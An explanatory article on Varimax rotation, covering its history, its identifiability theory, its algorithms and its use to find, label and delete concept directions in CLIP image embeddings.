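# Varimax rotation for finding concept directions in neural embeddings, and when the rotation is identifiable

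## Why does a low-rank description of embeddings leave its axes undecided?

Varimax rotation is a statistical method for choosing the axes of a low-dimensional summary of data. The psychologist Henry Kaiser published it in 1958 for analyzing test scores. Researchers now also apply it to the internal vectors of neural networks, hoping that each axis will match a concept a person can name, such as "butterfly" or "snow". The method is needed because the standard ways of compressing data determine which few dimensions to keep, but not how to draw axes through them.

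### Embeddings, directions and the SVD

An embedding is the vector of numbers that a neural network uses to represent one input, such as an image or a word. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, represents each image with 512 numbers. A single one of those numbers rarely has a readable meaning, and the matching task doesn't require it to have one. The task depends on the angles between image vectors and caption vectors, and rotating all the vectors together doesn't change these angles.

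Many researchers therefore look for concepts in directions rather than single coordinates. A concept direction is a direction in embedding space along which inputs differ in one human-readable respect. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) support this approach by pointing out that a network processes an embedding by taking its inner products with weight vectors, and these measure how closely the vectors align. This is a good argument that directions matter in a network's computation, but it is still a working assumption that "butterfly" has its own direction.

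Now stack the embeddings of n inputs as the rows of a matrix A with d columns. A low-rank description approximates A by a product of two thinner matrices,

$$A \approx ZY',$$

where the prime marks the transpose (rows and columns exchanged). The matrix Y has d rows and k columns, and each column is a direction of length one, at right angles to all the others. The matrix Z has n rows and k columns. Its entries are the loadings: the entry in row i and column j is the score of input i on axis j. For a single input the formula reads

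$$a_i \approx z_{i1}y_1 + z_{i2}y_2 + \dots + z_{ik}y_k,$$

a recipe with so much of the first direction, so much of the second, and so on. If the columns of Y are concept directions, Y is a concept dictionary and the recipe is one that a person can read. (Psychologists often use "loading" for the entries of the other matrix, which can confuse anyone who moves between the two literatures.)

The usual way to obtain such a product is the singular value decomposition (SVD), A = UDV', where U and V have orthonormal columns (length one, at right angles) and D is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values in descending order. Keeping the k largest singular values and the matching columns of U and V gives the truncated SVD, and no other matrix of rank k comes closer to A in total squared error. The factors are then Z = UD and Y = V. In some of their experiments, Zhao and colleagues used k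 = 50, replacing 512 coordinates with 50 loadings. If the analyst first subtracts each column's mean from A, the procedure is principal component analysis (PCA).

### Turning the axes leaves the fit unchanged

Let R be an orthogonal matrix with k rows and k columns, meaning that R'R = RR' = I, the identity matrix. Multiplying by R turns or reflects the axes and keeps all lengths and angles; statisticians call both operations rotation. Replace Z by ZR and Y by YR. Then

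$$(ZR)(YR)' = ZRR'Y' = ZY'.$$

The rotation doesn't change the approximation to A, so the reconstruction error stays the same. The new directions in YR are also still orthonormal. A good fit is therefore no evidence for one set of axes over another. The choice of axes has many degrees of freedom, because a rotation in k dimensions has k(k − 1)/2 independent angles, or 1,225 when k is 50.

For example, suppose the first direction stands for butterflies and the second for screws. A butterfly photograph has loadings (3, 0) and a photograph of screws has loadings (0, 3). If we turn both axes by 45 degrees, the loadings become about (2.1, −2.1) for the butterfly and (2.1, 2.1) for the screws. Both images reconstruct exactly as well as before, but anyone who tries to name the first new axis from its highest-scoring images will find butterflies and screws with equal scores.

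In real embeddings, axes taken straight from the SVD can mix unrelated concepts. Zhao and colleagues took CLIP embeddings of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and looked at the nine images with the highest loadings on an axis. One SVD axis mixed furniture with animals, and another mixed screws with knitwear. After a Varimax rotation, the top images on one of the corresponding axes showed butterflies feeding on flowers, and those on the other showed screws. They displayed only two of the 50 axes and picked one of those by hand, so the examples illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

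The SVD returns one particular set of axes because it adds a rule that the first axis must capture as much squared length as possible, the next as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. There is no general reason why the direction that captures the most squared length should be a single concept. In the Royal Statistical Society's printed discussion of Rohe and Zeng's *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference* (2023), the statistician Peter Hoff wrote that infinitely many factorisations give the same least-squares fit, and that the SVD selects among them by arbitrary constraints that do not come from the data.

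### From simple structure to statistical estimation

Psychologists faced this problem long before embeddings existed. Around 1904 Charles Spearman explained scores on mental tests by one general factor, which left no axes to rotate. Louis Leon Thurstone extended the method to several factors in the 1930s, and analysts then had to choose the axes. Rohe and Zeng give the example of an exam. Two dimensions may summarise the students' answers well under any choice of axes, but an analyst would like the linguistic questions to lie along one axis and the mathematical ones along the other.

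Thurstone proposed rotating the axes until the factor matrix had as many zeros as possible, which he called simple structure. Today this property is called sparsity. A matrix is sparse if most of its entries are zero, and approximately sparse if most are close to zero. Sparse loadings are easy to read because each row involves only a few axes. Thurstone wrote in 1947 that the idea had met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

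The protest had a solid mathematical core, which Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, set out. In their model a person's test scores X arise as

$$X = \Lambda f + U + \mu,$$

where f holds the person's hidden factors, Λ holds the weight of each factor in each test, U is error and μ is the average score. Suppose the factors are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one. Turn them by any orthogonal matrix and they are still independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one. Turn Λ to match, and X is unchanged. Two models with different factors thus predict exactly the same distribution of scores, and no quantity of data can separate them. This goes further than the identity for ZY'. The identity concerns the fit to one data matrix, whereas Anderson and Rubin's argument concerns everything that an observer could ever learn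 about X.

They also criticized the conventions that statisticians used to get a single answer. The rules they called "more or less arbitrary", with no meaning for psychology, included requiring Λ'Λ to be diagonal, as PCA does. They allowed that simple structure might have intrinsic meaning, but found it extremely difficult to establish whether Thurstone's five conditions were enough to fix the axes. They pointed out that one of the five was impossible as he had worded it.

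In their model, a person's hidden factors stay uncertain even after the rotation is fixed. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) explains that this is because a limited number of test scores cannot determine both the factors and a separate error for every test. This uncertainty is distinct from the choice of rotation, and it fades as the number of observed variables grows.

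Thurstone rotated axes by hand and judged their positions by eye. Kaiser's Varimax instead chooses them with a formula that favors axes with a few large squared loadings and the rest near zero. Computers made Varimax practical, and it became the most popular rotation method. For decades, textbooks reported Anderson and Rubin's result but still advised readers to rotate the factors because this made them easier to interpret.

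Rohe and Zeng argue that the practice worked because Varimax estimates something real. Anderson and Rubin's reasoning holds when the factors are Gaussian or the analyst looks only at means, variances and correlations. Otherwise it has a gap, which takes three definitions to explain.

Random variables are independent if knowing the values of some of them gives no information about the others. This is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated, which rules out only a linear relation. If two loadings are uncorrelated and have equal variance (transforming variables to have these properties is called whitening), they remain so after any rotation, so correlations cannot identify the original axes. Rotation can, however, destroy independence. If two independent loadings are each usually zero and rarely large, their scatter plot looks like a plus sign. Rotating it by 45 degrees produces an X, in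 which a large value on one axis nearly always comes with a value of about the same size on the other.

**Kurtosis.** The excess kurtosis of a variable X with mean μ is

$$\frac{E[(X-\mu)^4]}{\left(E[(X-\mu)^2]\right)^2} - 3,$$

where E denotes the average over the distribution. Subtracting 3 makes it zero for a Gaussian. (Rohe and Zeng leave out the subtraction, so their threshold is 3 where this one is 0.) A variable with positive excess kurtosis is leptokurtic. Suppose a loading equals 1 for the 5% of images that show snow and 0 for all the others. Its excess kurtosis is about 15. For a loading that is 0 or 1 with equal chance the figure is −2. Sparsity and kurtosis are linked: Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, is leptokurtic, provided its fourth moment is finite.

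A **signed permutation** is a rotation that only reorders the axes and flips their signs. With k axes there are k! × 2^k of them, which is 8 for two axes and 48 for three. They don't change the interpretation, since "butterfly" is the same concept whether it is listed first or fifth, and whether butterflies score +3 or −3. At best, a method of this kind can recover the axes up to a signed permutation.

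The old objection has a gap because, among distributions with independent components, only the Gaussian is unchanged by every rotation, a result that goes back to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell in 1860. So if the loadings are independent and not Gaussian, the axes affect the distribution of the data, though not its correlations. Rohe and Zeng prove that Varimax finds those axes, up to a signed permutation, when the loadings are independent and leptokurtic. They credit independent component analysis, a field that separates mixed signals, with having already used non-Gaussian data to fix a rotation. Their own contribution is to show that Varimax, which psychologists had used since 1958, can also do this, and that Thurstone, by demanding zeros, had unknowingly been checking that the loadings were leptokurtic.

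Rohe also wrote the CLIP study with three co-authors, extending the argument to neural embeddings. *SCoCCA* (2026), a later paper by other researchers on splitting image and text embeddings into concepts, includes the procedure among its comparison methods.

### The best rotation of a sample may mean nothing

Varimax scores every rotation and picks the one with the highest score. A highest score exists for any table of numbers, including pure noise, because the score varies smoothly with the rotation and the set of all rotations is closed and bounded. A finite cloud of random points is always a little denser in some directions by chance, and the best rotation lines up with those directions.

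Armstrong and Soelberg (1968), in *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, showed that factors extracted from random data can look meaningful. They took random Gaussian numbers from a published table, attached trait names arbitrarily, and presented the numbers as 50 employees' ratings of their supervisors on 20 traits. After the usual extraction and rotation, nine factors accounted for 71% of the variance and were easy to name. One joined warm, active, enthusiastic and ambitious, and they called it social leadership. They do not say which rotation criterion they used, but the warning applies to any criterion, because a reader can think of a plausible theme for almost any short list of words.

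Identifiability is a property of the distribution that the data come from, not of the sample. The axes are identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, that distribution determines them up to a signed permutation. With independent Gaussian loadings of equal variance, every rotation has the same varimax score in the full distribution. Each sample still has a highest-scoring rotation, but it is unrelated to the one from a fresh sample, however large the samples are. With independent leptokurtic loadings, the score in the full distribution peaks at the true axes, and the highest-scoring rotations from separate large samples are close to them.

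Thurstone asked whether a simple structure was unique. But as Rohe and Zeng observe, he did not think of the factors as draws from a probability distribution, so he had no true axes to estimate. He was asking whether an optimisation problem had a unique solution. Even a sample of noise can produce a unique solution, so this kind of uniqueness does not show that the solution has recovered true axes.

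Thurstone recommended plotting the factors against one another and looking for what he called radial streaks, lines of points running out from the centre. He warned that if the points fill a disc evenly, no placement of the axes is convincing. Zhao and colleagues drew this plot for CLIP. Embeddings of ImageNet photographs form clear streaks, while embeddings of random-pixel images form a round cloud, even after Varimax has rotated the axes to their best position.

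## How does the Varimax criterion choose a rotation?

The Varimax score is high when the axes run along the radial streaks in the data and low when they run between the streaks.

### The variance of the squared loadings

Let M be the matrix of unrotated loadings, either U or UD from the SVD, with n rows and k columns. Let Z = MR be the loadings after a rotation R. Kaiser (1958), in *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis*, proposed choosing the R that maximises

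$$v(R) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{ij}^4 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{ij}^2\right)^2\right].$$

Squaring a loading discards its sign, so an image that scores −3 on an axis counts as much as one that scores +3. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the n squared loadings on axis j, written as the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. The outer sum adds these variances over the k axes. The first term in each bracket therefore contains fourth powers of the loadings, and the subtracted term depends only on the column's sum of squares.

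Suppose the squared loadings of 100 images on one axis add up to 5. If five images have a squared loading of 1 and the rest have 0, their variance is 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0475. If every image has a squared loading of 0.05, the variance is zero. The axis is easier to name in the first case, since a person can look at the five images and ask what they share.

Varimax maximises the variance of the squared loadings. Its name can cause confusion with PCA, whose first axis maximises the variance of the loadings themselves. A rotation preserves the length of each row, so it can only move squared length between axes within a row. The criterion measures how unevenly the resulting squared loadings are spread down each column.

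### Why the score is highest on the axes

Rohe and Zeng explain the link with sparsity by considering a single point (x, y) on the unit circle, where x² + y² = 1. Its contribution to the fourth-power term is

$$x^4 + y^4 = (x^2+y^2)^2 - 2x^2y^2 = 1 - 2x^2y^2.$$

This equals 1 when the point lies on an axis, where one coordinate is zero, and falls to 1/2 when the point lies midway between the axes. In k dimensions, the same algebra gives 1 minus twice the sum of x_i²x_j² over all pairs of axes. This is 1 for a point on an axis and 1/k for a point whose coordinates all have the same magnitude, which is 0.02 when k is 50.

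For a point at distance r from the centre and at angle φ to the first axis, the contribution becomes r⁴(3 + cos 4φ)/4. Rohe and Zeng draw this as a curve shaped like a flower with four petals. The curve's distance from the centre at each angle is the point's contribution when the axes are turned by that angle. For a whole data set, they add the curves of all the points. In their example of 5,000 points with radial streaks, the petals of the total lie along the streaks. In a perfectly round cloud, the petals would cancel and leave a circle.

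Because of the factor r⁴, a point twice as far from the centre as another counts 16 times as much, so a few inputs with very large loadings can determine the directions of the axes.

Because it uses fourth powers, Varimax also promotes sparsity indirectly. It doesn't count zero loadings and rarely makes loadings exactly zero. The sum of the loadings' absolute values measures sparsity more directly, and *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Chen and Rohe, 2020) uses Varimax as a stand-in for it. The paper also reports that minimising the sum itself explained marginally more variance than Varimax in limited experiments.

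### A worked example

For example, four inputs might have loadings (√½, √½), (√2, √2), (−√½, √½) and (−√2, √2). These points lie on two perpendicular streaks, each halfway between the axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns them with the streaks.

| Loadings before | Squared loadings before | Loadings after | Squared loadings after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 0) | 1, 0 |
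| (1.41, 1.41) | 2, 2 | (2, 0) | 4, 0 |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.5, 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0, 1 |
| (−1.41, 1.41) | 2, 2 | (0, 2) | 0, 4 |

Before the rotation, the squared loadings on each axis are 0.5, 2, 0.5 and 2. Their mean is 1.25, and the mean of their squares is (0.25 + 4 + 0.25 + 4)/4 = 2.125. The variance on each axis is therefore 2.125 − 1.25² = 0.5625, and the variances of the two axes sum to 1.125.

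After the rotation, the squared loadings on the first axis are 1, 4, 0 and 0. Their mean is still 1.25, but the mean of their squares is now (1 + 16)/4 = 4.25, so their variance is 4.25 − 1.25² = 2.6875. The second axis has the same four values in another order, so the two variances sum to 5.375.

When the axes are turned by an angle θ, the score is 3.25 − 2.125 cos 4θ, which rises steadily from its lowest value at 0 degrees to its highest at 45. Each column's sum of squares stays at 5 and the dot product of the two columns stays at zero, so these quantities cannot distinguish 0 degrees from 45.

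### When Varimax reduces to a sum of fourth powers

In the example the column term never changed, and the whole gain came from the fourth powers. The same is true whenever M = U. The columns of U are orthonormal, so

$$(UR)'(UR) = R'U'UR = R'R = I,$$

and every rotated column again has a sum of squares of exactly 1. The column term is then 1/n² for each axis whatever R may be, and maximising v is the same as maximising

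$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} z_{ij}^4.$$

This is the quartimax criterion, which is older than Varimax. If the data are centred, each column of UR also has mean zero, and the mean fourth power of its entries is its kurtosis times a constant. Varimax on U therefore chooses the axes that maximize total excess kurtosis.

According to Kiers (2016), a commentary on Kaiser's paper, Kaiser introduced Varimax to fix a fault in quartimax. The rows of Kaiser's loading matrix were mental tests, and quartimax is equivalent to maximising the variance of the squared loadings within each row. This makes each test simple to describe, but it allows every test to have its large loading on the same axis, a "general factor". Kaiser thought simple columns mattered more, so he maximised this variance within each column instead. This fault can't arise with U, because all its columns have the same sum of squares.

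When Varimax is applied to UD, the column term depends on the rotation. If the two singular values are 2 and 1, the columns have sums of squares 4 and 1, and the squares of those sums add up to 17. After a 45-degree rotation, both sums are 2.5 and their squares add up to 12.5. The criterion subtracts this total, divided by n², so this term favours the rotated position. Knüsel (2008) points out in *Factor Analysis* that the subtracted term is smallest when all the columns have equal sums of squares. Varimax on UD therefore favours both sparsity and columns with equal sums of squares. Zhao and colleagues apply the criterion to UD, while Rohe and Zeng apply it to U, and the two choices can give different axes.

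Despite this pull, any rotation that leaves at most one non-zero loading in every row maximises both quartimax and Varimax, by a theorem restated in *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (Fukasaku, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025). If the columns of M are also linearly independent, no other rotation does so except for reorderings and sign flips. Knüsel concludes that Varimax doesn't always reach its maximum at an ideally simple structure, because in his example a matrix with only one non-zero loading per row scores lower than a matrix with a mixed row. But no rotation turns one of these matrices into the other, so a single analysis would never compare them.

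Fukasaku and colleagues prove that a rotation can leave at most one non-zero loading in each row only if the rows of M fall into at most k groups, with rows in the same group parallel and rows in different groups at right angles. A photograph of a butterfly in the snow would violate this condition because it would load on both concepts. They also prove that Thurstone's looser kind of simple structure, which allows several non-zero loadings in a row, need not maximise either criterion. In their simulations of perfectly simple structures, quartimax gave more interpretable results than Varimax. This surprised them because Varimax has the better reputation for such cases.

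Thurstone's box data show what can happen when most rows are mixed. The data consist of 26 quantities computed from the three dimensions of boxes, such as the product or ratio of two sides, so the sensible axes are known in advance. In *Penalized varimax*, Trendafilov and Gragn ran ordinary Varimax without row normalisation from 100 random starting points and found only one maximum, with a score of 6.24. At that maximum, the first dimension of the box has loadings of 0.61, −0.22 and 0.74, so it is spread over all three axes. They then added a penalty for columns with unequal sums of squares. One of the resulting solutions gives that dimension loadings of 0.98, −0.04 and 0.14. This solution is easier to read, but its ordinary Varimax score is only 5.37, so a better search for the highest score would not have found it.

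### Kaiser's method: two axes at a time

With more than two axes, no formula gives the best R directly. Kaiser instead rotated one pair of axes at a time, because a formula gives the best angle for each pair.

Let (x, y) be an input's loadings on the two chosen axes, and define

$$s = x^2 + y^2,\qquad u = x^2 - y^2,\qquad w = 2xy.$$

Turning the axes by θ leaves s alone and replaces u by u cos 2θ + w sin 2θ. The two squared loadings are (s + u)/2 and (s − u)/2, and their variances add up to half of Var(s) + Var(u). Since s is fixed, the task is to make the variance of the new u as large as possible. This is a two-variable PCA on u and w, and its solution is

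$$\tan 4\theta = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(u,w)}{\mathrm{Var}(u)-\mathrm{Var}(w)}.$$

Chavent, Kuentz and Saracco (2011), in *Orthogonal rotation in PCAMIX*, express the same angle using sums instead of variances. They show that the score is a constant plus a cosine of 4θ, so within any quarter turn it has one peak and one trough, 45 degrees apart. The tangent formula holds at both, and the signs of its numerator and denominator determine which is the peak. *Principal Component Analysis versus Factor Analysis* (2021) reproduces Kaiser's table of the four sign combinations. For example, if the numerator is positive and the denominator is negative, 4θ is between 90 and 180 degrees.

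In the worked example, u is 0 for all four inputs, while w takes the values 1, 4, −1 and −4. The covariance is 0, Var(u) is 0 and Var(w) is 8.5, so tan 4θ = 0/(−8.5). Because the denominator is negative, 4θ = 180 degrees and θ = 45 degrees. An angle of 0 degrees also satisfies the equation, but it minimizes the criterion. If the numerator and denominator are both zero, the criterion has the same value at every angle in that plane, so the data don't determine the rotation there.

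The full procedure applies this step to axes 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, and so on through all k(k − 1)/2 pairs. It repeats the sweep until the angle for every pair is zero. No step can lower the score, because turning two axes leaves the other columns unchanged. A sequence of these plane rotations can build any set of orthonormal axes, up to sign, a classical result that Kim, Roy and Das (2026) use in *BOOOM*. Kaiser ran his analyses on an IBM 701 and credited John Caffrey with both the first program and the name "varimax".

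### The iterative SVD method

Modern software often turns all the axes at once. Knüsel describes a version that goes back to a 1971 textbook by Lawley and Maxwell, and the R Project's source code for its `varimax` function (R is a free statistics language) follows the same steps:

1. Start with R = I and compute Z = MR.
2. Build a matrix C with the entries c_ij = z_ij³ − z_ij m_j, where m_j is the mean squared loading in column j.
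3. Compute B = M'C and its SVD, B = PΔQ'.
4. Replace R by PQ', compute the new Z and return to step 2.

Apart from a constant factor, C is the gradient of the score with respect to the loadings. Its entries equal z(z² − m), which has the same sign as z when the loading is larger than is typical for its column and the opposite sign when it is smaller. Following the gradient therefore makes large loadings larger and pushes small ones towards zero. But only a rotation may change the loadings, so they can't move independently. Multiplying C by M' converts these changes into a k × k matrix B, and PQ' is the orthogonal matrix closest to B.

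R stops when the sum of the singular values in Δ grows by less than one part in 100,000 in a round. At the solution, this sum equals n times the Varimax score.

Suppose the method starts on the worked example with the axes turned by 10 degrees, 35 degrees short of the streaks, where the score is 1.62. The first round turns the axes about 5 degrees past the streaks and raises the score to 5.24. The next two rounds bring them within 3 and then 2 degrees, on alternating sides, with scores of 5.33 and 5.36.

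When it starts from the original position, however, the method never moves. The points are symmetric about the axes, so B is a multiple of the identity matrix and PQ' = I. The axes stay at the worst possible position, and the stopping rule is satisfied. Kaiser's formula finds the right angle there in one step, and a random initial rotation would also let the iterative method move. Exact symmetry is unlikely in real embeddings, but the example shows that a program can stop normally without having found a maximum.

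Gradient projection is a related method that moves R a limited distance along the gradient, then uses an SVD to find the nearest orthogonal matrix. The program in *Computer code for the general gradient projection rotation algorithms* halves the distance whenever a step doesn't improve the score enough. It solved a quartimax problem with 20 rows and three axes in 15 iterations. The iterative SVD method doesn't control its step size this way, and Knüsel warns that it can fail to converge. In his example, which uses a related criterion, the procedure alternated between two positions indefinitely. Averaging the old and new loadings at each round made it converge in 24 iterations.

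### Many maxima, one set of axes

Several rotations always tie for the highest score. A signed permutation, which reorders the axes and may flip their signs, leaves the score unchanged because the criterion sums the variances across axes and uses only even powers of the coordinates. Every best rotation therefore belongs to a family of k! × 2^k equally good rotations, about 3 × 10⁷⁹ when k is 50. Zhao and colleagues search only among rotations without a reflection, which halves the size of the family without excluding any set of axes.

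Anyone comparing two runs of a program therefore has to match the axes and signs first. (A search can also end at a local maximum with a lower score, which is a real failure and not a relabelling.)

### Row normalisation

Kaiser noticed that the fourth powers gave his tests unequal influence. The sum of squared loadings in a test's row, its communality, measures how much of the test's variance the factors explain. A test with communality 0.6 has four times the influence of one with communality 0.3. Kaiser saw no rational basis for these weights, so he adopted David Saunders's suggestion to divide each row by its length, find the rotation, and then restore the original lengths. Psychologists call this version normal Varimax and the plain one raw Varimax.

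Kaiser also offered a theoretical reason for the normalisation. With two clusters of tests, each lying along a single line, the normalised solution doesn't depend on how many tests are in each cluster. Kiers objects that this result fails for more than two factors, and that with two factors it holds for any criterion that uses column variances. According to Rohe and Zeng, Kaiser later recommended dropping the normalisation.

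Normalising every row to length one before applying Varimax can change the rotation it chooses. Take two inputs with strong loadings, (3, 0) and (0, 3), and four with weak ones, two at (0.5, 0.5) and two at (−0.5, 0.5). Raw Varimax leaves the axes where they are, because the strong inputs dominate the fourth powers. After normalisation, the four weak inputs outweigh the two strong ones, and Varimax rotates the axes by 45 degrees. This is a serious concern for embeddings because an input close to the origin has small loadings on all k directions, and those loadings may be mostly noise, yet normalisation gives it the same weight as the clearest example of a concept.

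Software packages differ on whether they apply Kaiser normalisation by default. R's `varimax` function does, according to its manual page, The R Project's *Rotation Methods for Factor Analysis*. The GPArotation package's `Varimax` function, spelled with a capital V, does not, and R Documentation's *Apply the Kaiser normalization when rotating factors* describes this difference as confusing. The epca package contains a copy of R's function with normalisation off by default, according to R Documentation's *Varimax Rotation*.

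Rohe and Zeng use the raw criterion, and their proof that Varimax recovers the true axes applies to that version. Rescaling the rows of U also generally leaves its columns no longer orthonormal, so the criterion no longer reduces to fourth powers. R's `varimax` function rescales the rows by default, so their method requires `varimax(U, normalize = FALSE)`.

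## How is Varimax applied to a model's embeddings?

Zhao and colleagues published their procedure for CLIP in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, after a preprint in June 2025. They run a trained CLIP model on a set of images and factorise the resulting embeddings, without changing the model's weights.

### From embeddings to loadings and directions

Their main example uses the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 photographs reserved for evaluating models. The procedure has four steps:

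1. Stack the image embeddings as the rows of A, then scale the rows and columns to get a new matrix Ã.
2. Compute the truncated SVD, Ã ≈ UDV'.
3. Find the rotation R that maximises the Varimax score of UDR.
4. Set Z = UDR and Y = VR.

With the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and k = 50, the matrices have these shapes:

| Matrix | Rows × columns | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A and Ã | 50,000 × 512 | one embedding per row |
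| U | 50,000 × 50 | left singular vectors |
| D | 50 × 50 | singular values on the diagonal |
| V | 512 × 50 | right singular vectors |
| R | 50 × 50 | the rotation |
| Z | 50,000 × 50 | loadings, one row per image |
| Y | 512 × 50 | concept dictionary, one direction per column |

Z and Y together hold about 2.5 million numbers, a tenth of the 25.6 million in A.

Zhao and colleagues adapt an algorithm that Rohe and Zeng call vintage sparse PCA. The original algorithm rotates U and V separately so that both factors can become sparse, and it needs a third matrix to record how the two sets of axes relate. Zhao and colleagues instead compute one Varimax rotation from the loadings alone and apply it to both the loadings and the directions in Y.

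Because the columns of V are orthonormal, Z also equals ÃY. Each loading is therefore the inner product of an image's scaled embedding with a concept direction. To compute the loadings of a new image, an analyst scales its embedding in the same way and multiplies it by Y, without repeating the SVD or the rotation.

Suppose a photograph of a butterfly in the snow has loadings of 0.6 on a butterfly direction, 0.3 on a snow direction, −0.1 on a screw direction and 0 on the other 47. Its scaled embedding is then approximately

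$$0.6\,y_{\text{butterfly}} + 0.3\,y_{\text{snow}} - 0.1\,y_{\text{screw}}.$$

The directions are orthonormal, so the squared length of this sum is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Butterfly accounts for 78% of it, snow for 20% and screws for 2%. The negative loading on screws only means that the image is on the opposite side of the origin from the screw photographs.

### Naming the concepts

The rotation returns 50 numbered directions without names. The simplest way to name one is to find what its highest-scoring images have in common, as with the butterflies and screws.

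Zhao and colleagues add a second method, which uses the fact that CLIP embeds text in the same space as images. They take a pool of M text descriptions, stack the text embeddings in a matrix T with M rows and 512 columns, and compute

$$L = TY.$$

Column j of L gives each description's loading on concept j, and the few descriptions with the highest loadings become that concept's label. ChatGPT generated these descriptions of ImageNet classes.

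The two methods agree on the butterfly concept, where all four descriptions mention a butterfly feeding. For the concept whose top images show screws, the four descriptions are of two drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a set of screwdrivers. The direction may stand for thin, straight objects in general, or the pool may have no good description of screws. We can't tell which from the labels alone, because the method always returns the best descriptions in the pool, even when none of them fits. Zhao and colleagues list this dependence on the pool as a limitation.

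The modality gap also complicates text labels. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, and *SCoCCA* cites earlier findings that a flat boundary can divide them. If the gap were only a constant shift, it would add the same number to every entry in a column of L. The ranking of descriptions for one concept would stay the same, but one description's loadings would not be comparable across concepts. *SCoCCA* removes such a shift by subtracting each group's mean embedding from the embeddings in that group. But the two groups also differ in shape, which centring doesn't correct.

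The sign of each axis must also be chosen, because Varimax doesn't determine it. If butterfly photographs score −3, the highest loadings belong to images without butterflies, and both labelling methods describe the wrong end of the axis. Rohe and Zeng therefore flip axes where necessary to make their skewness positive, which puts the long tail on the positive side. In their analysis of citations among 22,688 academic journals, the median skewness of the factors was 8.1, so there was little doubt about which end to label. Zhao and colleagues' published algorithms don't include this step, but it is easy to add.

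If the inputs come with text, words from that text can be used to name the factors. Rohe and Zeng label a group of journals with words from the journals' titles. For each word, they compute its share among the journals with positive loadings, giving more weight to higher loadings, and its unweighted share among the journals with negative loadings. The word's score is the square root of the first share minus the square root of the second. A word that is common everywhere gets a low score, while "surgery" scores highly for the medical factor. The same calculation would work for photographs with captions.

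When the classes are known, *SCoCCA* averages the image embeddings of each class and matches its concept directions to these averages one to one, choosing the matching with the highest total cosine similarity. This gives every direction a different name, but it also assigns class names to directions that represent backgrounds or textures.

Another approach, SpLiCE, avoids the naming problem by choosing the words first. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings* (2024) introduced the method, which writes each embedding as a weighted sum of a few concepts from a fixed vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues object that a vocabulary may not fit the true concepts, and prove a lower bound on the reconstruction error when no combination of the vocabulary's vectors reproduces the true directions. But a vocabulary with more than 512 words will usually span all 512 dimensions, so some combination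 of its vectors reproduces any direction exactly. The bound is then zero, and any reconstruction error comes from restrictions on the weights, such as allowing only a few words per image.

### Deleting a concept

To delete snow from the example photograph, an analyst changes its loading from 0.3 to 0 and adds up the remaining terms. The other loadings stay the same because the directions are at right angles. For any scaled embedding a, deleting direction y is the projection

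$$a_{\text{new}} = a - (a \cdot y)\,y.$$

Applying the formula to the full embedding keeps everything the 50 concepts don't capture. Zhao and colleagues instead rebuild each embedding from the remaining concepts, which also discards the other 462 dimensions. To separate the two effects, they compare the result with a reconstruction from all 50 concepts.

They use deletion to remove misleading cues. They first test this on Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 photographs in which the land or water background tends to match the type of bird, so a classifier may rely on the background. They write descriptions that pair a type of bird with a background, and rank these for each concept. If the top descriptions share a background but name different birds, they treat the concept as background and set its loading to zero in every image. They then classify each edited embedding by whether its cosine similarity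 is higher with the text "a landbird" or "a waterbird".

For photographs from wildlife cameras, they write one set of descriptions about animals and another about locations, then delete the concepts that align with the location descriptions. In both cases, the choice of what to delete depends on the label, so deleting a mislabelled direction removes the wrong information. If several directions encode background information, deleting one leaves the others in place.

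*SCoCCA* also tests replacing one concept with another by moving the first concept's loading to the second and setting the first to zero. In the example, this would turn 0.3 of snow into 0.3 of another background.

### Choosing the number of concepts

Increasing the number of components, k, never makes the reconstruction of the embeddings worse, so reconstruction error alone can't determine the right k. People often plot the singular values in descending order instead and stop where they level off. Rohe and Zeng found this misleading for the journal citations. The values seemed to level off before the 50th, but the 96th to 100th components still had radial streaks, and the 100 rotated factors matched recognisable academic fields.

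Changing k, the number of singular vectors kept, also changes the concepts. The first 50 singular vectors are the same at k = 50 and k = 100, but Varimax rotates all the retained axes together, so adding more can change every axis. With k = 10, three leading statistics journals had their largest loadings on a computing factor and an economics factor, while the *Annals of Probability* was grouped with mathematics. With k = 50, all four journals were grouped in a factor for probability and statistics, which split into two at k = 100. Broad factors tend to divide into narrower ones as k grows, but they can also recombine, as they did here at k = 50.

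Rohe and Zeng conclude that no single k is correct and that the choice depends on the purpose, though they accept that there is an upper limit beyond which the factors behave like noise. When analyzing embeddings, a concept missing at k = 50 may therefore appear at k = 100, and a concept found at only one value of k is somewhat suspect.

### Scaling the rows and columns

The preprint's scaling step starts with the sum of each row of A. It adds the average row sum to each of these, and divides each row by the square root of the result. It treats the columns in the same way. If D_r and D_c are diagonal matrices that hold the adjusted sums for the rows and columns, then

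$$\tilde{A} = D_r^{-1/2} A D_c^{-1/2}.$$

Zhao and colleagues took this step from network analysis, where it prevents noise from producing extreme values in the singular vectors. In the citation data, a row sum is the number of journals that a journal cites, so it is never negative. The median is 4 and the largest is 5,556.

Embeddings have negative coordinates, so their sums can be negative. If three images have row sums of 6, 2 and −5, the average is 1 and the adjusted sums are 7, 3 and −4. The last has no real square root. An adjusted sum just above zero would be almost as bad, because dividing by its square root would make that image's coordinates very large. The formula also fails if the analyst has already centred the columns, because every column sum is then zero.

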